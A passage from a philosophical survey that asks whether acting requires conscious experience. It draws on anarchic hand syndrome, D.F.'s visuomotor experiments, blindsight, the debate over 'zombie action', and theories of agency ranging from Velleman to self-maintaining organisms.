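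In anarchic hand syndrome, which follows certain kinds of brain damage, one of the patient's hands pursues goals that she rejects. It may grasp a doorknob, grab the steering wheel while she is driving, or lift a cup of tea that she knows is too hot to drink. Patients hold it back with the other hand and complain that it "has a mind of its own".

Something must represent the goals of these movements, because the hand lifts the cup to her lips rather than flailing about. Bayne denies that the patient has a volition to lift it. The sight of the cup sets off the movement, and nothing she knows or wants affects it. He contrasts this with someone who breaks a resolution by reaching for a doughnut. That person wouldn't reach for it if he learned that it was poisonous, but Bayne knows of no evidence that such news would stop an anarchic hand.

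He concludes that starting and guiding a movement is not enough for volition, and argues as follows that volitions must also be conscious:

1. A volition belongs to the person, and not merely to some part of her.
2. A representation belongs to the person only if it can contribute to the central coordination of what she does.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to this.

The first two premises seem reasonable, and adding them to Shepherd's account would improve it by clarifying when a plan-state is the agent's own. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Bayne supports by appealing to perception. Information that we don't consciously perceive can speed up or slow down our thinking, but he thinks we have to be conscious of it to weigh it against our intentions and desires.

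Block warned against this inference in the case of blindsight, where experience and access are missing together and neither absence need explain the other. Bayne's evidence also comes entirely from human beings. It may show that human minds can coordinate only what is conscious, but he concludes that unconscious volition is impossible in any mind. He notes that volition might have to be conscious in some kinds of mind but not in others, and his evidence fits that weaker view equally well.

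The case of the anarchic hand is ambiguous in the same way. The patient seems not to experience the hand's movements as her own, but the movements are also unconnected to anything she believes or intends. That lack of connection alone would explain why they aren't her actions.

### Whether content depends on experience

A different argument concerns the content of intentions. An intention to catch a mouse must represent a mouse. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Horgan, Tienson, Graham, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici, hold that only conscious states have content of their own and that all other states derive their content from conscious ones. If they are right, a system without experience has no content of its own, and so no intentions of its own to carry out.

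The cat at the mousehole shows why someone might accept this view. Its behaviour fits waiting for a vole as well as a mouse, but when a person thinks about a mouse, it seems definite to her what she is thinking about. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality attribute this to the character of the experience. Mendelovici adds that theories that base content on causes often get the content wrong. People see a blue cup as blue because of the complicated way it reflects light, but the cup just looks blue to them, not like something that reflects light in a complicated way.

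Searle defends a weaker connection. He allows unconscious beliefs and desires, but holds that a state can be about something only if it could become conscious. This claim depends on what "could" means. Suppose some people are in the same brain state as we are when we want water, but can never become aware of wanting it. If they want water because that state produces awareness in *us*, then a creature can have a desire that it could never become conscious of.

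The usual alternative explains content by what a state does. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on its proper function, which is roughly what past states of that kind did that explains why such states still exist. If the cat has a kind of brain state that persisted because it helped the cat's ancestors catch mice, that state can represent mice whether or not the cat feels anything. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses this theory to defend the idea of mental processes that can never become conscious, since the theory defines content independently of consciousness.

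Semler argues that none of the most popular theories of belief requires experience. They explain belief by inner representations, by patterns of behaviour, or by causal relations between a state, its inputs and what the agent does. She gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, although there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Semler thinks the same is true of intentions, and that there is nothing it is like to intend to raise an arm, even if the arm feels heavy.

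Bayne agrees that lasting states need not be conscious, so he would accept the point about Kaitlyn's belief, but he would dispute it for an intention that is moving the arm now. Semler says that she needs to show only that *some* beliefs, desires and intentions involve no experience, but this wouldn't show that an agent with no experience at all could have them. Many citizens of a democracy never vote, but it doesn't follow that there could be a democracy in which nobody votes. Kaitlyn's belief might have its content only because she can also think consciously about Switzerland.

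Desire is a harder case for Semler, because some theories define it partly by pleasure. She replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire. This works against theories that appeal to pleasure at getting what one wants, but not against those that appeal to pleasure at the prospect of getting it, which comes before the desire is satisfied. She has a better example, in which Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. This desire need not feel like anything. But if it gets its motivating force from a further goal that does involve feeling, a being with no feelings might have no such desires.

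The argument from content threatens some accounts of action more than others. The 1943 analysis would survive it, because it needs only a signal of the remaining error, but that analysis was never an account of action. Shepherd's plan-states must represent something as to be done, and Wu's inputs are mental states, so both accounts depend on a theory of content. Functional theories have not settled what makes the cat's goal a mouse rather than a vole. Experience may not settle it either, since a mouse and a perfect mechanical copy could look the same to the cat. Horgan and his colleagues accept that what some thoughts refer to depends partly on surroundings, not on experience alone.

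### Deliberation and understanding

Semler cites Himma (2009) for the view that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. This matters for action because someone who acts for a reason must presumably understand it. A device might print the advantages of two routes and select the one with more, but if nothing in it understands what a route is, it has hardly considered where to go. Searle's Chinese Room example encourages this thought. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, and he understands neither the questions nor his answers.

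The man in the room is conscious throughout, so whatever he lacks is not experience. The example may show that following rules is not enough for understanding, but it would take another argument to show that experience would supply that understanding. A functional theorist could say that understanding a route means being able to follow it, describe it, compare it with others and notice when it is blocked.

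Deliberation also can't be necessary for every action. Thinking a problem through is itself something people do, unlike having the solution pop into their heads, so each act of deliberation would require an earlier one, a regress like the one Pavese raised about planning. People also duck and drum their fingers without deliberating. So even if Himma is right about deliberation, the argument applies only to the more reflective kinds of action.

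### Knowing without observing

Anscombe's claim that an agent knows what she is doing without observation concerns knowledge, though it can sound like a claim about experience. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. If someone asks a woman why she is sawing a plank, and she replies that she didn't know she was, the question doesn't apply and she isn't sawing it intentionally. If she replies that she is making a shelf, she need not have been thinking about this as she worked. As Wong (2025) puts it in *Interrogating artificial agency*, the reasoning just has to be available to her.

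Many psychologists hold that people judge themselves to be acting on the evidence of a feeling of agency. Anscombe's agent doesn't need this evidence. She knows that she is making a shelf because that is what she has set out to do, whatever sensations she has in her arms. Bayne argues that experts keep this practical knowledge because they remain conscious of their volitions, though more of the detail moves to the margins of consciousness. His explanation assumes that the knowledge depends on experience, which Anscombe's claim doesn't imply.

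If asked why she was moving her tongue, the reader would say that she hadn't realised she was. By Anscombe's test, she wasn't moving it intentionally. But she may still have faintly felt the movement, and she may have been the one moving her tongue.

### What Wong asks of an agent

Philosophers usually ask which parts of a person's behaviour are actions, and assume that the person can act. Wong argues that for infants, simple animals and machines, one must also ask whether they can act at all.

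There are two established ways to decide whether a system is an agent. One is to examine its architecture, meaning how it works inside. Theorists have proposed that agents need a capacity for reasons, central control over their parts, or a lifelike organisation that maintains itself. Because these theorists start from familiar agents, they risk chauvinism, since they may mistake a peculiarity of those agents for a requirement. The other way is to examine the system's behaviour and ask whether we can make sense of it only by treating the system as an agent. This risks seeing agents where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people describe even moving triangles and circles as doing things.

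Wong therefore asks for both kinds of evidence, with fine-grained tests of the specific abilities behind a system's general performance. Wong does not require experience, and mentions what acting feels like only as one of the things that the ordinary contrast between doing and undergoing captures. Wong's doubts about ChatGPT rest on its weak results in tests of abstract reasoning and on how little anyone understands about what produces its abilities, not on a lack of experience. The test results are now out of date, since later language models, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored much higher on the original version of one such test.

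None of this refutes the view that acting requires experience. Its defenders can treat experience as one more architectural requirement, and Wong gives no argument against doing so. But Wong's warning about chauvinism applies. As far as we know, all the agents we are sure of are conscious, but they are also all alive and made of cells. Defenders of the view need a reason to think that experience is a condition of agency and not just another trait these agents share.

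### What each side would have to show

Philosophers sometimes imagine a zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. Suppose a zombie hails a taxi. It levels its arm when someone bumps into it, and lowers its arm when it sees that the taxi is full. It succeeds as often as a person would, and the sight of the taxi guides its arm in the same way as it would guide a person's.

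Those who say that the zombie isn't acting need to show that without experience its inner states would have no content, or would not be its own. They can't rely on the fact that people usually feel themselves act, or that people use information better when they are conscious of it, because the zombie uses information just as well as a person does. They also have to say either that Frankfurt's spider has experiences, or that its walking is no more an action than the movement of a spider whose legs someone pulls with strings.

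Those who say that the zombie is acting need to explain how, in a being that has never experienced anything, a state can be about a taxi and belong to the one whose arm goes up. Examples of idle tongue movements and inattentive drivers don't explain this, and neither do experiments in which people control movements without awareness, because the subjects are all conscious people. Merely describing the zombie doesn't help either, since a defender of phenomenal intentionality will reply that it has no intentions and only moves as if it did. Semler is right that several theories of belief would allow a zombie's state to be about a taxi, but their popularity isn't enough to show that any of them is correct.

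## What people can control without awareness

Psychologists can find out how much of a person's control over her movements depends on what she experiences. In several well-known experiments, visual information that people could not report guided their movements. Some philosophers have concluded that much of what people do is zombie action, which is action guided by vision that the agent is not conscious of.

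### The card and the slot

The most famous subject of these experiments is a woman known as D.F., who survived carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. The poisoning damaged an area on both sides of her brain that processes the shapes of objects. She still sees colours and textures, but she cannot recognise objects by their shape or say which way they point.

David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues stood a disc with a large slot in front of her and set it at random angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that her descriptions of the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty when asked to reach out from arm's length and put her hand or a card through it. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as she began to reach. In a later version, she posted a plaque through the slot accurately but could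 not turn it to match the slot while her arm stayed still, so her problem was not simply one of putting what she saw into words.

To explain these results, Milner and Goodale proposed that the visual system has two streams. The ventral stream, which runs to the temporal lobe, would let people recognise things and give them conscious vision, while the dorsal stream, which runs to the parietal lobe, would guide movement and contribute nothing to conscious vision. D.F.'s injuries are mainly to the ventral stream. Damage to the parietal lobe can cause the opposite problem, optic ataxia. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* (2024), people with this condition describe what they see fluently but have great difficulty acting on it.

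Thomas Schenk has questioned whether the division in D.F. is between perceiving and acting. According to *Sharing the World* (2025), he found that she did well at both kinds of task when they depended on distances from her own hand, but badly when they depended on distances between other things. For example, she could say which of two dots was nearer her finger, but not which was nearer a cross. Schenk also argued that she relies on touch, since she normally feels an object at the end of each grasp and could use this to adjust the next one. In *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014), Whitwell, Milner and Goodale still hold that she uses vision to fit her hand to an object. Touch may help her keep her movements accurate, but she could hardly use it to find the angle of a slot that someone had just reset at random before her hand reached the slot.

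D.F.'s dorsal stream may not be intact either. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (2014) describes a detailed analysis of her brain that found thinner cortex in part of the parietal lobe on both sides. Her abilities are therefore poor evidence of what a healthy dorsal stream can do by itself. But these objections weaken the theory of two streams more than they weaken the finding that matters here, which is that she accurately posted a card through a slot whose angle she could not report.

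### Corrections that people do not notice

People with healthy brains also correct their movements without realising it. In 1986 Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc reported that when a target moves during a person's eye movement, the person adjusts their reach towards it without noticing that it moved. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod reported that people given false visual feedback about the path of their hand corrected the path without being aware that they had done so.

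These results fit the feedback analysis, since Wiener had already allowed that the report of the remaining error might be unconscious. They also fit Frankfurt's account, which doesn't require an agent to notice her adjustments. But they don't show that experience plays no part in guiding the movement. A woman reaching for a target that moves may see it clearly before and after the move and miss only the change. Her experience of where the target is now could be guiding her hand, even though she never compares it with where the target was.

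Shepherd, in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* (2016), writes that people often make fine adjustments as they move and are rarely aware of them. He doubts that many people have the impression that conscious vision controls details like how wide they open their fingers, so experience does not mislead them about this.

### Walking around unseen obstacles

In blindsight, a person seems to lack experience of the object itself, not just awareness of a change in it. At 52, a man known as TN had two strokes, 36 days apart, that destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which small white circles appeared at 64 positions on a screen, and he reported none of them. According to *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, he behaves as a blind person in daily life, using a stick to find obstacles and another person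 to guide him.

In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that TN could nevertheless walk along a corridor and avoid the obstacles in it. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research, describes this as more interesting than the usual blindsight experiments, in which patients guess only because someone makes them. Nobody told TN when to turn or helped him to do it.

Similar behaviour had appeared much earlier in a monkey, Helen, after Larry Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then a student of Weiskrantz's, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he sat and played with her, offering treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and seven years later she could run around a complex arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts.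 Helen couldn't say whether she saw anything, so TN, who says he sees nothing, matters more to the argument.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that such denials don't show a lack of experience. In his view, blindsight is degraded conscious vision, which patients fail to report because it is so poor. Suppose a target gives a patient an impression of strength 3, an empty screen gives him one of strength 1, and he says he sees something only when the strength reaches 10. He will deny seeing any target. But if he has to say which of two screens contained the target, he can choose the stronger impression and be right every time. His answers would look like evidence of unconscious vision, even though he faintly experienced each target.

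Some blindsight patients are clearer cases of control without awareness than others. Those with what researchers call type II blindsight report some awareness of the stimulus, though not of a visual kind. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* (2024) describes JK, who became cortically blind after a car accident although scans found no damage to his primary visual cortex. His remaining conscious experiences interfere with his movements, and the paper presents this as unusual because in other patients such experiences help. If such experiences do help other patients, their successes are weak evidence for control without experience. TN is a harder case for Phillips, since extensive testing found no sign that he was aware of anything visual. But someone with some visual awareness could also fail to report a circle at any of 64 positions if their standard for saying "I see it" was strict enough.

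### Unseen cues and the choice of task

Information that people do not consciously perceive can affect more than the details of a movement. In 2007 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found that unseen cues could alter how people prepared for a task. *Desynchronization and rebound of beta oscillations* cites their work among the evidence that even the higher processes organising behaviour use such information.

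This is a problem for Bayne's view that only conscious representations can contribute to the central coordination of what a person does. However, people seem to use unseen information less flexibly. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (2025), people could briefly remember and use an unseen target if it appeared where a cue had led them to expect it, but they performed at chance if it appeared elsewhere. Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012), in *Consciousness and cognitive control*, suggest that unseen cues work when they explicitly signal a need to change how information is processed. When events only imply that need, people seem to adapt only if they are conscious of those events.

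Brain scans show a similar mixture. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word that may spell the name of a different colour. *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control* (2016) used a version in which stimuli that people either could or could not see came first. The visible stimuli activated a wide network of regions involved in handling conflict, and the unseen ones activated only part of it. In one region near the middle of the frontal lobe, 68 of the 77 small volumes of brain that responded to the unseen stimuli also responded to the visible ones.

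People can use information more flexibly when they experience it, but the experience may not be the cause. Experimenters usually stop people from seeing a stimulus by showing it very briefly or covering it with another, which may also weaken the signal in the brain. Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, propose that conscious and unconscious processes may use the same brain mechanisms and largely perform the same computations, and differ mostly in the quality of their representations. If they are right, the weak signal could explain both why people do not experience the stimulus and why they cannot do much with it.

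### The dispute over zombie action

*The Case for Zombie Agency* (Wu, 2013) separates three claims. The Minimal Thesis is that some of the visual representations that directly guide ordinary bodily actions are unconscious. The Strong Thesis is that most of them are, and the Total Thesis is that every mental representation guiding such actions is unconscious. Wu defends only the Minimal Thesis.

He relied partly on a 1998 experiment by Angela Haffenden and Goodale, who tested healthy people with a version of the Ebbinghaus illusion. Two discs of the same size sat inside rings, and the disc inside the small ring looked larger than the one inside the large ring. In one task, the experimenters measured how far apart people opened their finger and thumb as they reached for a disc. In the other, people used their finger and thumb to show how big the disc looked. The lights went out as soon as they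 began to move, so they could not correct either response by sight.

People's estimates followed the illusion and were larger when the disc looked larger. The opening of the hand during the reach showed no statistically significant difference between the two discs. From this Wu argued as follows:

1. The visual state that guides the reach represents the disc as the same size whichever ring surrounds it.
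2. On at least some trials, the person's conscious vision represents the disc as a different size from that.
3. If the state guiding the reach were conscious too, the disc would look two different sizes at once.
4. It does not look that way.
5. So the state guiding the reach is not conscious.

The argument depends heavily on the data. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and researchers still disagree about how much such illusions affect grasping. Wu set these disputes aside because he wanted a form of argument that would also apply to other cases, such as D.F.'s grasping and the unnoticed movement of a target.

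Christopher Mole, whose 2009 paper Wu was answering, accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Mole suggests in *Embodied Demonstratives* that a disc can look two sizes at once without the person noticing, because she sees the sizes in different ways. She sees the disc as about so big, which she could show with her fingers, and also as something to reach for *thus*, where "thus" is defined by a hand movement. Similarly, a pianist who plays by ear may hear a chord as playable with a certain hand shape without knowing which notes are in it. Mole thinks D.F. consciously sees the slot's angle in this way, as something to post a card through *thus*, and cannot report it because this kind of experience is of little use for anything but reaching.

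Wu had objected that the gesture comes too late to contribute to the vision that shapes it, because the lights go out before the hand has taken shape. Mole replies that the pianist hears how to play the chord before he plays it. He also cites an experiment by Schenk and Milner in which D.F. could tell squares from rectangles better than chance when she was about to reach for them, even though she called out her answers before her hand moved. Wu thinks she may have been aware of the movement she was preparing rather than the shape she was looking at. But if that awareness also guided her hand, she would still not be a zombie agent in Mole's sense, because a conscious state would be controlling her action.

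Mole's proposal explains the results but is very hard to test. He suggests that D.F. has an experience she can use for little except reaching, so her inability to report the angle is not evidence against his proposal. He needs to show only that nobody has ruled out such an experience, and he seems to be right about that.

Mole also denies that the Minimal and Strong Theses conflict with common sense. Common sense requires only that a woman who picks up a disc has a conscious representation of it that helps to explain her movement. Many unconscious representations might come between that one and the movement of her fingers, perhaps enough to make the Strong Thesis true. It would be surprising, however, if none of her visual awareness of the disc helped to control her hand.

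In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?*, Wu later rejected his own case for zombie action. Reporting what one sees requires attention and concepts, and according to the two-streams theory, both depend on the ventral stream. When D.F. says she cannot see the slot's angle, she may be accurately reporting a gap in her ventral vision. If so, her report doesn't show whether her dorsal vision is conscious. Wu applies the same reasoning to people with blindsight and to his own assumption that the disc looks only one size.

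Wu's argument is a strong objection to anyone who infers from the two-streams theory and D.F.'s reports that her dorsal vision is unconscious. But it does not show that the dorsal stream produces experience, and it depends on the streams being as separate as the theory claims. If D.F. uses dorsal information to say which dot is nearer her finger, some of that information reaches her reports, and her denial that she sees the slot's angle may be better evidence than Wu allows.

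### When conscious vision seems to help

Milner and Goodale hold that conscious vision contributes to planning an action, which includes choosing a goal and identifying the right object. They distinguish this from programming the action, which includes setting the details of the movement and controlling it as it unfolds. Shepherd argues that conscious vision sometimes contributes to programming as well, and cites three studies.

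Gonzalez and colleagues (2008) had people grasp objects against a background that distorted the objects' apparent size. The illusion affected their grip when they used the ring finger and thumb, an awkward grip that few people practise, but not when they used the index finger and thumb. McIntosh and Lashley (2008) had people repeatedly pick up matchboxes, then gave them boxes of a different size with similar covers. The size people expected influenced both their reach and the shape of their hand. Caljouw and colleagues (2011) had people hit a ball towards a point on a figure whose arrowheads made it appear to be somewhere else. When the experimenters reversed the arrowheads after the swing had begun, people changed the speed of their hit to suit the point's new apparent position.

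The third study is the most useful for Shepherd, because the change came after planning was over. He admits that some processing in the ventral stream is unconscious, but thinks it ad hoc to credit the adjustment to unconscious information when that information matched what people consciously saw. He is probably right that the same information affected both their experience and their swing. But the processes that produced the illusion might have altered the two separately, in which case the swing would have changed in the same way even if the experience had no effect on it.

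Shepherd makes a similar case for the experience of trying, that is, of directing effort towards carrying out an intention. In 1993 Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with a drug that left them fully conscious, and then tried to move. They felt great effort, and felt their limbs move slightly in the wrong direction. When they cut off the blood supply to block the remaining signals from their muscles, the illusory movements stopped but the experience of trying continued. In another study that year, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett paralysed four volunteers. The volunteers were sure they had tried to move, and one said "I know my brain tried", although they felt no effort in the muscles they were trying to use.

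The muscles sent back no feedback, so this experience cannot have come from matching feedback to a prediction, as some theories of the sense of agency would require. Shepherd concludes that the brain activity behind the experience of trying is part of the activity that directs the action. The studies are consistent with this but do not establish it, because a signal that registered the command to the muscles without helping to direct the action would also survive paralysis. Shepherd accepts that some actions may lack the experience. He writes that on a long walk his legs can seem to move more or less of their own accord.

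### From unaware episodes to agents without experience

Even if Phillips and Mole are both wrong, and D.F. and TN have no experience of the things that guide their movements, it would not follow that a being with no experiences at all could act. D.F. heard the instructions, saw that there was a slot and consciously intended to post the card, though she had no experience of the slot's angle. TN could feel the floor under his feet and knew that he was walking.

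More experiments of this kind would not remove the difficulty. Researchers rely largely on a person's own report to conclude that her vision was unconscious, so they need a subject who has experiences and can report them. Sleepwalking might come closer to action without any experience, and Wu limits his claims to ordinary actions partly to leave that possibility open. But a sleepwalker would be a clear example only if he had no experiences at all while walking and was still acting, and both are hard to establish.

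Wu notes that the Total Thesis would make philosophical zombies agents. But the thesis might not be enough to show this, because people would still have experiences even if every state that guided their actions were unconscious. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could trace the content of the unconscious states to those experiences.

Evidence that conscious vision helps people control their actions does not show that such control requires consciousness. Even if people redirect a swing because of what they consciously see, a different kind of being might redirect one by other means.

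Wu's later paper raises a more radical possibility, that any visual state that guides an intentional action is conscious. D.F. would then have experienced the slot's angle, although she could express this only by posting the card. A zombie could not use vision to guide an intentional action, because the visual state that guided it would be an experience. Wu claims only that the experiments do not refute this principle. Someone who argues that zombies cannot be agents could not assume it without argument, since the dispute is about whether a being can act intentionally without experience.

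## When a goal and its pursuit belong to the whole agent

Nobody doubts that D.F. herself posted the card, and not just some region of her brain, whether or not she experienced the angle of the slot. It is much harder to say what makes this true. A homing torpedo also corrects its course, but many people would say that it merely tracks its target mechanically. They might mean that a mechanism inside the torpedo does the steering, and not the torpedo itself. Or they might mean that hitting the ship is the navy's goal and not the torpedo's.

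These are separate complaints. A conscript who marches to a place his officers have chosen does the marching himself, although the goal is theirs. A woman's kidneys help keep her alive, which is a goal of hers, but she does not do the filtering herself. A theory of action that leaves out experience has to answer both, or it may describe only mechanical goal-tracking.

### The disappearing agent

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), the philosopher David Velleman complained that the agent disappears from causal theories of action. In these theories, desires, beliefs and intentions inside a person cause her arm to rise, but the person herself does nothing. Velleman described the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

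Velleman's objection to the causal story was that it also fits people who fall short of full agency, not that it is false. An addict injects heroin because he wants it, though he would rather be able to stop. In another of Velleman's examples, a man quarrels with an old friend over something minor. He later realises that old grievances had led him to resolve, without noticing, to end the friendship. This resolution had shaped what he said, and he might say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

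Velleman looked for a mental state that could do the agent's job of weighing motives and backing one of them. An ordinary desire cannot do this job, because a person can disown it. He settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons, because someone who looks for a good reason to disown that desire is already acting on it. In his collected essays, Velleman (2014) argues that acting for reasons depends on a constitutive aim of action, something that makes an action successful simply as an action.

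This may describe what is special about reflective people, but it would deny spiders any part in their own walking. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, argues that the complaint is at least as pressing for simple movements such as reaching for food, which bears and giraffes also make. If inner states cause the reach, why isn't the animal just being moved by those states?

McAdam answers by comparing an agent with a football team. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, the team scores a touchdown because the game gives the players roles in pursuing the team's aims. Similarly, an agent moves itself when one of its parts causes the movement and that part's function is to produce behaviour that serves the whole agent.

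McAdam applies the idea to robots too, but serving the whole is not enough, since digestion also serves the whole animal. For human beings, McAdam therefore picks out one part, the faculty of desire, whose function is to track what is good for the person and set her in pursuit of it. A torpedo would need some counterpart to desire. Its steering gear exists to bring it to its target, but gear that only follows a signal is a doubtful candidate.

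Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks Velleman should not have looked for the agent among inner events. She imagines Jane hearing a detailed account of the electrical and chemical events that occur when someone moves his arm at will. The account never mentions the person, so Jane will find nothing in it that raises an arm, because raising an arm is something a person does. In Hornsby's view, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, in doing so exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and the arm rises because she tries.

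Hornsby admits that this is circular. For people the circularity may be harmless, since we already know that they have such capacities. But the account doesn't help with a bacterium or a torpedo, where we want to know whether it has any such capacity.

### Whole organisms and central systems

Tyler Burge extends agency to much simpler organisms. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge holds that an organism acts when its behaviour is functional, involves the whole organism and issues from its "central behavioral capacities". It doesn't have to perceive or represent anything, so he can count the paramecium as a primitive agent. The paramecium acts when it swims by beating its many cilia together, but presumably not when it digests, although digestion is just as useful to it.

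Pollon objects that "central" is too vague. A paramecium has no central nervous system, and locating its central capacities in the nucleus doesn't fit Burge's examples either. One could interpret the term so strictly that only creatures with beliefs and desires act, or so loosely that anything that moves acts. No experiment could then count against the theory, so Pollon concludes that it is trivial. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it seems too harsh on the basic idea, since a cell swimming plainly differs from one of its parts working.

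Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. The water flea *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, moves up and down in the water each day, using several kinds of sensory information to find the best overall place for its competing needs. Pollon treats this as the basic form of agency. The proposal gives some content to the idea that the whole animal is moving, because the movement has to serve several of its needs at once. However, a robot vacuum cleaner that trades off dirt against battery charge does something similar, and it fails the test only because its needs are not biological.

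Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, gives "central" a more exact sense, at least for primates. He wants to explain when guidance belongs to the whole individual rather than just a subsystem. He starts with a macaque searching some bushes for raspberries, moving its attention from spot to spot until it finds them. When a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view, its attention jumps there. Buehler holds that the macaque guides its attention during the search but not when the object captures it.

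Both shifts depend on what psychologists call a priority map, which ranks the places in a scene. Attention goes to the highest-ranked place. Suppose a red patch in the bush has a priority of 6 and a leaf has a priority of 2, so attention goes to the patch. If a sudden flash then scores 9, attention moves to the flash. A system that responds to physically striking stimuli gives the flash its score, regardless of what the macaque is looking for. The patch gets its score from the macaque's search for berries. The macaque's executive system, which coordinates its other psychological systems, keeps a picture-like memory of a berry active, and this raises the priority of places that look like berries.

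Psychologists identify the executive system by what it does:

- **Switching** from one task to another, such as from looking for a berry to reaching for it.
- **Maintaining** relevant memories, such as what a berry looks like.
- **Inhibiting** distractions and habitual responses.

Not every inner influence on attention is guidance. People who have repeatedly searched for a green diamond later find it hard to ignore one while looking for a red circle. Their memory of the earlier searches draws their attention away from their current goal, so it can hardly be what makes the present search theirs.

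An experiment by Olivers and Eimer (2011) helps distinguish a goal from a mere memory. They had people memorise a colour, search a display, and take a memory test. The memorised colour influenced where people's attention went during the search. This effect doubled when people could not predict whether the search or the test would come first, and so had to keep both tasks in mind. Buehler infers that the executive system gives extra resources to whatever the person is currently pursuing. In another study, people's attention strayed to distractors more often when they had to do sums or generate random numbers during the search, presumably because the executive system had fewer resources left for it.

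*Agential capacities* points out that thermostats and the hormonal system also contain feedback mechanisms, so a causal theorist can't simply say that an intention guides movement through feedback. Buehler also says in the paper that the executive system is itself a subsystem. Why, then, should its control amount to the macaque's control if the visual system's control does not? Buehler answers that the executive system brings the other subsystems together in the service of the individual's goals. This is a real difference between the two systems, but the answer assumes that we already know which goals are the individual's.

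A philosopher who commented on the paper raised a different doubt, about whether we understand the executive system any better than we understand guidance. Buehler can partly reply that psychologists can at least measure switching and inhibition. Absent-minded actions are a harder test. A man pacing while he thinks about chess seems to be using his executive resources for the chess. Perhaps the pacing is still his because his executive system could intervene, much as Frankfurt's driver could take the wheel. Buehler does not claim to have shown that every action requires executive control.

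Buehler also does not know whether spiders have an executive system. In his example, a jumping spider guides her legs as she walks towards her prey, but not when they contract at the touch of something toxic. To cover such animals, he conjectures that all agents have some central structure that coordinates their subsystems, though it need not be psychological. He suggests that even the membrane of a ciliate, such as the paramecium, might qualify, which makes "central" nearly as loose a term as it was for Burge.

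### Serving a purpose and having one

A torpedo with an excellent central system might still pursue someone else's goal. Philosophers have long distinguished the purpose of a knife, which comes from its makers and users, from the purposes of organisms, which grow, repair themselves and reproduce through their own activity. Kant added that the parts of an organism are means and ends for one another. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the feedback analysis of 1943 left this distinction unclear, and that a goal must originate in the agent whose goal it is.

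Hans Jonas had made a version of this complaint in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose with having one. A servomechanism serves the purposes of the people who use it, but nothing is at stake for the mechanism itself. Jonas traced the difference to need. An animal must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to continue existing, whereas a machine exists whether or not it is running.

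Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that hunts innocent people against its maker's wishes does not refute Jonas. He could agree that the weapon isn't doing what its maker wanted, and add that it has nothing to gain from the hunt either. But his contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than it looks. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive, rather like a machine being switched off and on again.

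In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde made self-maintenance part of an explicit definition. They set three conditions:

1. **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
2. **Asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its exchanges with its surroundings, and isn't only pushed about by them.
3. **Normativity.** It regulates these exchanges by a norm, which comes from what it needs to keep itself going.

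A bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies all three. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and if it fails to find food, the failure is its own and not a designer's. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat. A candle flame comes closer, since it keeps itself alight by melting wax and drawing in air. But it does nothing to find more wax when the candle is low, so it seems to fail on regulation.

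Theories that tie norms to self-maintenance have trouble with animals that do not put their own survival first. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and she often eats him. If his norms came only from keeping himself alive, this would look like a disastrous mistake, but cannibalised males father more offspring, and the somersault appears to be what he was trying to do. Nahas thinks that such theories leave too little room for the variety of goals that explain behaviour. He proposes instead that agents pursue a way of life, made up of many goals that fit together over the whole life cycle. This accommodates the spider but provides a less definite test than self-maintenance does.

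Fred Dretske, who developed his theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), looked for the source of a goal in learning. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and turns on the heating. The strip controls the heating because an engineer noticed that it indicates the temperature and connected it, so what it indicates matters to the engineer but not to the thermostat. Dretske contrasted this with a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. Some state in the bird already indicated butterflies with that appearance. After the bad meal, that state begins to make the bird avoid them because of what it indicates. The bird's own history has given the state this job. If the bird later refuses a harmless butterfly that looks the same, the state has failed at its job, and the bird has made a mistake.

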